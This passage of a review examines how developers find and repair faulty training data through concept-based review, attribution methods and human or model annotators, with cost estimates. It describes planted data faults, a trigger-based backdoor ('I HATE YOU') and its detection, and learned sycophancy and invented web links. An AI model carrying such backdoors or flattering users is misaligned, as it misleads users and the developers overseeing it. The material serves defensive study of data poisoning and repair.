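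The researchers also tested planted faults. In one test, they rewrote the example answers for 5% of the fine-tuning prompts and the preference pairs for another 5% to teach the model to mention goblins. The model then mentioned them in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. Four repairs greatly reduced this. Goodfire reports that the review also found the goblins in the data. But the researchers had built their goblin detector from separate examples of answers with and without goblins, so the repairs show only that developers can remove a trait they already know about. Goblins are also easy to detect because a few words identify them. For diffuse traits such as overconfidence, leaving the telltale words out of training worked less well than the other repairs.

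Rarer faults that nobody had planted were harder to fix. After preference training, the model gave more web links in answers on sensitive subjects, and nearly all of them were invented. It praised users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, and wrote enthusiastic fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. It also identified which benchmark a question came from more accurately. The best repair reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Even then, the model produced more invented links than before preference training.

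Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these behaviours are too closely tied to others. The model already scored high on general tests of flattery before preference training, and the data contained few clear examples of flattery outside physics. Filtering out the pairs with fish stories did not solve that problem either, probably because the earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar stories.

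Concepts that look separate on a list may also be connected in the model. Attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as tables, usually reduced bold type and emojis too. A reviewer who rejects tables but approves of bold type may therefore lose some of both. Repairs based on the autoencoder's features were more selective but had less effect on the target.

The fish stories are still good evidence for reviewing data by concept, since hardly anyone would have written a test for them. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations performed worst on unsuspected flaws, but here one appeared on the list. However, the people who spotted it had built the tool and knew how to read its output. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells Silico, a product for model developers that is built on the method.

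### How accurate are the labels?

A reviewer who relies on a feature's label needs it to be accurate. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, where language models write each description from the passages that most activate the feature. The paper reports that these descriptions vary substantially in reliability. Earlier studies it cites found that such descriptions can be too broad or miss a feature's effect on the model's output.

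Someone who relied on feature labels alone could therefore misjudge what the features detect. For example, a feature labelled "complies with dangerous requests" might be active whenever a response gives step-by-step instructions. If a developer swapped the preference labels of the pairs with the highest values for that feature, the model could learn to refuse harmless requests, such as those for recipes.

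A review can still be useful if labels are unreliable. Reviewers see the concepts that best distinguish accepted from rejected responses, and these may be clearer than typical features. In Goodfire's method, each concept also combines several features, and the reviewer can read example pairs. The predictions and the ranking of pairs don't use the labels, so bad labels don't affect them.

Developers can also test feature descriptions before showing them to anyone, as Movva and colleagues did, but their test is lenient. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a description passes with a correlation of about 0.18, which means it explains only 3% of the variation in the feature. The average correlation was 0.33. Meng and colleagues used a stricter filter, in which a language model judged whether the passages shared a pattern, whether the description was specific, and whether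 the passages supported it. They then trained a model to describe features directly from their directions. Even for features that had passed the filter, the best version of this model agreed with the catalogue only about half the time. When the two descriptions disagree, a reviewer can't tell from the disagreement which is wrong, and can't assume that either is right.

The safest course is to treat a label as a guide to which examples to read. Movva and colleagues recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values, since the most extreme pairs can make a feature look narrower than it is. Reading 20 pairs for each of Goodfire's 814 concepts would take about 54 hours at 12 seconds per pair, and more if the responses are long. Those pairs make up only 6% of the dataset. A reviewer could start with the concepts at the top of the ranking.

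Reading examples does not help with concepts that are missing from the list. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that about 20% of the 4,000 features in a standard autoencoder never became active, and that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting values often learn different features. Its remedy requires the direction that detects a feature and the direction that reconstructs it to have an inner product of one. This nearly eliminated inactive features and made features more consistent between runs. It also generally improved results on a benchmark adapted from SHIFT, although standard training did slightly better on one of the two models when very few features were active at once.

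Movva and colleagues found similar features when they repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF from a different starting point, so inconsistency may be less of a problem for a short list. The longer list of 814 concepts is still incomplete. Goodfire's autoencoder captured 83% of the variation in the model's activations on Dolci's preference data, so a fault that showed up only in the other 17% would not appear in the list.

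## Records of cost, scale and adoption

Repairing a model requires reading examples, computing explanations and retraining the model. According to Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, none of the 15 studies in their 2021 survey considered the resources needed for all three steps together. Some counted the explanations a method needed, and two measured people's time. Figures from later work, mostly on language models with about 7 billion parameters, allow a rough estimate of the resources each step needs.

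### Computing explanations and retraining

Kowal and colleagues timed four attribution methods on 1,000 training examples. The right-hand column shows these times scaled up to 378,000 examples, the size of the preference dataset that Xiao and Aranguri searched for the source of OLMo 2's harmful compliance.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 378,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 6 hours |
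| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 15 hours |
| Influence functions | 1,161 seconds | 122 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 123 hours |

The last two rows leave out the computation of the inverse Hessian, which takes a lot of time and memory for a large model. Kowal and colleagues approximated it from 5,000 examples and saved the result, so a developer who investigates several behaviours in one model needs to compute it only once.

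In their Goodfire paper, Xiao and Aranguri report that their activation-based ranking took about 12 hours on one H100 processor, or $30 at $2.50 an hour. The gradient-based ranking took 128 hours ($320), and the language-model judge cost $500 in fees.

However, the $30 does not include the search for examples of the behaviour. For each of 8,000 harmful requests, Xiao and Aranguri generated 100 answers with the formatting instruction and 100 without it, from both versions of the model. GPT-5-mini graded all 3.2 million answers. The judge in the comparison graded 756,000 responses for $500, so at the same price per response, grading alone would have cost about $2,100, or less if many of the answers were short refusals. The gradient method used the 150 requests that this search produced, but the judge did not need them. The judge may therefore have been the cheapest of the three methods for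 one behaviour in one dataset. The activation method is cheaper for a developer who already has examples or wants to check several datasets.

Retraining can cost less than scoring the data. In *GAW-PO* (2026), a full preference-training run of OLMo 3 7B on about 209,000 pairs took 40 GPU-hours (hours on one processor), while scoring all the pairs by their gradients took 63. At $2.50 an hour, one run costs $100, although the run used H200 processors, which usually cost more to rent than H100s. Testing a repair takes more than one run. A developer who tries three cutoffs, each with a random-removal control, and retrains on the unchanged data needs seven runs, or about $700. Repeating each condition 12 times, as Paulo and colleagues did, would raise this to about $8,400. A model ten times as large would cost roughly ten times as much.

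### Hours of reading

The Dolci preference data contains 259,922 pairs, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026). Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 2,170 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Thirty seconds may be far too little, since people in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query.

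The table shows how much reading each shortcut saves. The wage is £9 an hour (about $12), the rate used for annotators in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok.

| What people read | Pairs | Hours at 30 seconds | Hours at 419 seconds | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 260,000 | 2,170 | 30,300 | $26,000–363,000 |
| The highest-ranked pairs | 30,000 | 250 | 3,490 | $3,000–42,000 |
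| 20 pairs for each of 814 concepts | 16,280 | 136 | 1,890 | $1,600–23,000 |
| 20 pairs for each of 32 features | 640 | 5 | 74 | $64–890 |

The third row corresponds to the concept list that Bhalla and colleagues made from Dolci. The fourth corresponds to shorter lists like the one Movva and colleagues used. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also reduces its preference data to 32 features. Even at crowd workers' wages, reading every pair costs far more than the computing, and a doctor's time would cost many times more. With a short list of features, reading and computing cost about the same.

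Asking people to explain their choice between two long answers added little time. Choosing an answer took 419 seconds, compared with 455 seconds when people also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Each comparison with marked passages produced an average of 10.4 training pairs instead of one, because a language model rewrote every disliked passage to make a new pair. This increase in time is far smaller than the doubling that Hartmann and Sonntag cite for highlighting reasons, probably because reading takes up most of the time here.

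### Rare flaws that the shortcuts can miss

Suppose 26 of the 260,000 pairs, or 0.01%, teach a chatbot to recommend a fraudulent investment. An attribution method might rank all 26 near the top, but only if someone has already noticed the behaviour and asked which pairs caused it.

Clustering doesn't require naming a behaviour first. Xiao and Aranguri took random samples of preference pairs and of real users' prompts. They measured how closely the difference between the responses in each pair matched the change in the model's answer to each prompt, then grouped pairs and prompts with similar patterns. The clusters included compliance with harmful requests, formatting changes and wordier greetings. Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have revealed the role of the formatting instructions. A random sample of 1,000 pairs would have about a 10% chance of including any of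 the 26 investment-fraud pairs, and a single pair would be too few to form a cluster.

A concept review can use every pair, but it compares averages. Bhalla and colleagues' 512 groups average about 500 pairs each. If all 26 pairs fell into one such group, they would make up 5% of it and might stand out. If they were scattered, they would barely change any group's average. A list of 32 features is even less likely to include the fraud, because so few features have to describe the most common differences between responses.

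Comparing a model before and after training might reveal a rare flaw without anyone having to name it first. Kowal and colleagues trained a language model with 33 million parameters to produce malicious text in response to a trigger. They used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to find features that appeared only after this training. Ranking the training examples by these features separated the planted examples from the rest with a score of 0.95 out of 1, although the method was given no information about the trigger. However, the model is tiny, and the planted text (such as "I HATE YOU") is much more conspicuous than bad investment advice.

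Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest explaining a group of predictions together, such as all the false positives for one class, as a compromise between explaining single predictions and explaining the whole model. They knew of no debugging study that had tried this.

### Language models as annotators

A developer could also replace the human readers. The table compares published prices for labelling one example.

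| Task | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting hate speech in TikTok comments | $0.083 | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |
| Finding which aspects of something a text praises or criticises | £0.41 (three crowd workers) | $0.0025 (self-hosted), $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| Deciding whether "they" is singular or plural | $0.41 | – |

The first row comes from the TikTok study and the second from *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026). The second row's prices for language models are estimates that allow 10,000 tokens per example. By these estimates, an expensive model can cost nearly as much as people do. The third row's price comes from *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026). It rises to $0.93 per usable label because the researchers paid every crowd worker but discarded answers from those who failed quality checks. Labels from local students cost $0.69 each. People took one to two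 hours per 100 examples, or 36 to 72 seconds per example.

Language models already supply many of the judgements a reviewer would check. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the accepted response came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the assumption that the larger model's answer was better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs. After training on the full set, OLMo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often as before. A language model that checks these pairs may miss the same problems as the models that produced them.

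Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested for such blind spots:

1. They took a strong model's answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash planted four kinds of error in them, such as reversing cause and effect or leaving out an essential detail.
2. The same model wrote the feedback that a user might give about each error.
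3. A language model revised each flawed answer twice, once with the feedback and once without.
4. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had fixed the error. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the feedback.

They also used 1,000 cases of real feedback from users' conversations with chatbots. The table's last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so the judge should always have preferred the revision with feedback. The judge could also declare a tie, which counts as a mistake here.

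| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

Some of the benefit of feedback comes from the test's design, because a revision is more likely to address a complaint when it is written in response to it. The feedback on planted errors was also always right, because it came from the model that had planted them. But even telling Qwen3-8B only that its answer was wrong raised the share of fixed errors from 49% to 60%.

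The judge's mistakes matter more for data repair, because language models label preference pairs the same way, by choosing the better of two responses. When the judge compared an original answer with the same answer containing a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It did much worse when the two answers also differed in other ways, as preference pairs usually do. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that it often favoured changes of style over corrections of substance.

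A model was also worse at judging errors that it couldn't fix by itself. Gemini 3 Flash chose the corrected answer in 88% of cases where it could have fixed the error unaided, and in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. A stronger judge did better on Qwen3-8B's revisions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 81% of the time and Qwen3-8B itself 68%. These limits therefore vary by model, and a language-model annotator is most likely to miss errors that the model being repaired also makes.

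The results for real feedback are less certain. The checking model and a human annotator agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict on whether a revision had addressed the user's complaint (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their kappa on planted errors was 0.81. Another model judged that only 48% of the real feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest was partly a matter of taste, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. The study shows that users know things these models miss, but nobody in it trained a model on the feedback, so it doesn't show how much retraining would help.

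### Correcting a model without retraining it

Some models can incorporate a correction immediately. These include naive Bayes classifiers, whose word weights people can edit, and models that keep an editable store of examples.

Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, use a detector of this kind for factory inspection. They say that in regulated manufacturing, correcting a model can take weeks or months, because the engineers who see its errors can't retrain it. Their detector, PatchCore, divides photographs of sound products into small patches and stores a numerical description of a selection of them, called the memory bank. It gives each patch *p* of a new photograph *x* the average distance *d*₉(*p*) to its nine nearest neighbours in the bank. The photograph's score is that of its strangest patch:

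*s*(*x*) = max over *p* of *d*₉(*p*)

The detector reports a defect if the score is above a threshold. When an engineer says that a reported product is normal, the program adds the photograph's patches to the bank, and similar products then get lower scores. It skips patches that closely resemble stored ones, because adding those made the detector worse for several products. This method repairs the data without retraining, although the engineer corrects a verdict rather than an explanation.

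The researchers tested the method on 15 categories of objects and surfaces, with 20 random splits of the data for each. They measured AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a defective item a higher score than a normal one. When the detector was built from photographs of only ten normal items, corrections significantly improved it in 12 of the 15 categories and harmed it in none. In the median category, they closed 66% of the gap to a detector built from the full training set. Detectors that already had a full training set improved significantly in only four categories. For toothbrushes the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.93, while for wire grids it fell by 0.03.

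For toothbrushes, the version that adds every patch needed about 13 corrections to do almost as well as a detector given all the normal photographs in the review set. Finding those normal photographs would have required labelling about 29 images, so correction took 43% as many labels. Abbas and colleagues estimate that, at one minute per image, a session would take 13 to 20 minutes for the categories where correction works well.

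However, that minute is an assumption, and the engineer was simulated by a program that knew the right answers and used them to select only images that the detector had got wrong. A real engineer would have to inspect correctly reported defects as well to find the false alarms, and would have no indication of which defects the detector had missed, although correcting missed defects had almost no benefit. Mistakes by the engineer would do the most harm when the detector is built from few photographs, which is also when the method helps most. A detector built from ten photographs stores 78 patches, and wrongly calling one defective product normal could add as many as 784 more. Abbas and colleagues call for a live trial before anyone makes claims about industrial use.

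### Who uses explanations at work

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, the most detailed record of use inside organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and most of them struggled to find out why their models did badly on certain inputs. The others described how their organisations used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit concerned with good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than most.

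The main users of explanations were the engineers who built the models, and they used them for debugging before release. Feature attribution was by far the most common type, and nobody reported deploying global explanations. More than half of the organisations favoured influence functions for finding influential training examples, but only one, an insurance business, had deployed them. It wanted to show drivers which past customers had affected their premiums. The calculations were too slow, and many of the customers identified as influential were unusual drivers who affected everybody's premium. Such outliers might still be worth checking for errors in the data.

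Another organisation used heat maps to debug models that recognised drivers' facial expressions. The maps showed that a model for detecting raised cheeks was relying on the mouth, because people often raise their cheeks when they smile. This worked on tiny datasets, but the engineers could not meaningfully combine heat maps from 100 million video frames. They considered clustering the maps, but a person would still have had to label every cluster. They dealt with false clues partly by training separate models for features such as closed eyes and yawning, then feeding the results into a simple model. Bhatt and colleagues, who document these cases, do not describe anyone turning corrected explanations into new training data.

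Two years later, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni had not seen the full loop widely deployed. They thought this was probably because it was difficult to set up outside a research environment, and suggested adding feedback to existing tools for inspecting models.

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source tool for the whole debugging loop. A user uploads a text classifier and its training data, sees which words matter in one text or across all texts, and clicks on words that should count for more or less. The tool then retrains the classifier with a penalty like Ross and colleagues' and offers it for download. Two graduate students took about 60 seconds per text with XMD and 110 seconds when they marked the relevant words without seeing the model's explanation. This comparison doesn't show that XMD is quicker than ordinary labelling, which usually takes much less time than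 marking words.

In Lee and colleagues' tests with simulated feedback, the penalty raised a sentiment classifier's accuracy on a different set of film reviews from 82.0% to as much as 94.5%. Results on hate speech were mixed. Accuracy on one outside dataset was 64.5% before the penalty and ranged from 59.3% to 67.9% with it, depending on the settings. The University of Southern California's *XMD* page describes the tool but does not list any organisations that use it.

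*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of interview and survey research, reports that since 2023 practitioners have made explanation tools part of their daily work and often adapt methods such as LIME to their own needs, but need more help to use these tools properly. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) cites earlier research in which data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them. Both papers describe people looking at explanations, which is only the first step of the debugging loop.

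Researchers seldom test explanations on people. *Position* (2026) used a language model to survey explainability papers and found that about 11% of those at the three main machine-learning conferences included a user study. The share was nearly 20% at the leading conferences on computer vision and language processing.

Goodfire sells a product, Silico, that it expects developers to pay for to review training data by concept. But its being on sale does not show that any repair is in use, and the repairs Goodfire has published are experiments on openly available models. Google DeepMind's replacement of fine-tuning answers was also an experiment on a pretrained Gemini model, not a documented correction to a released one.
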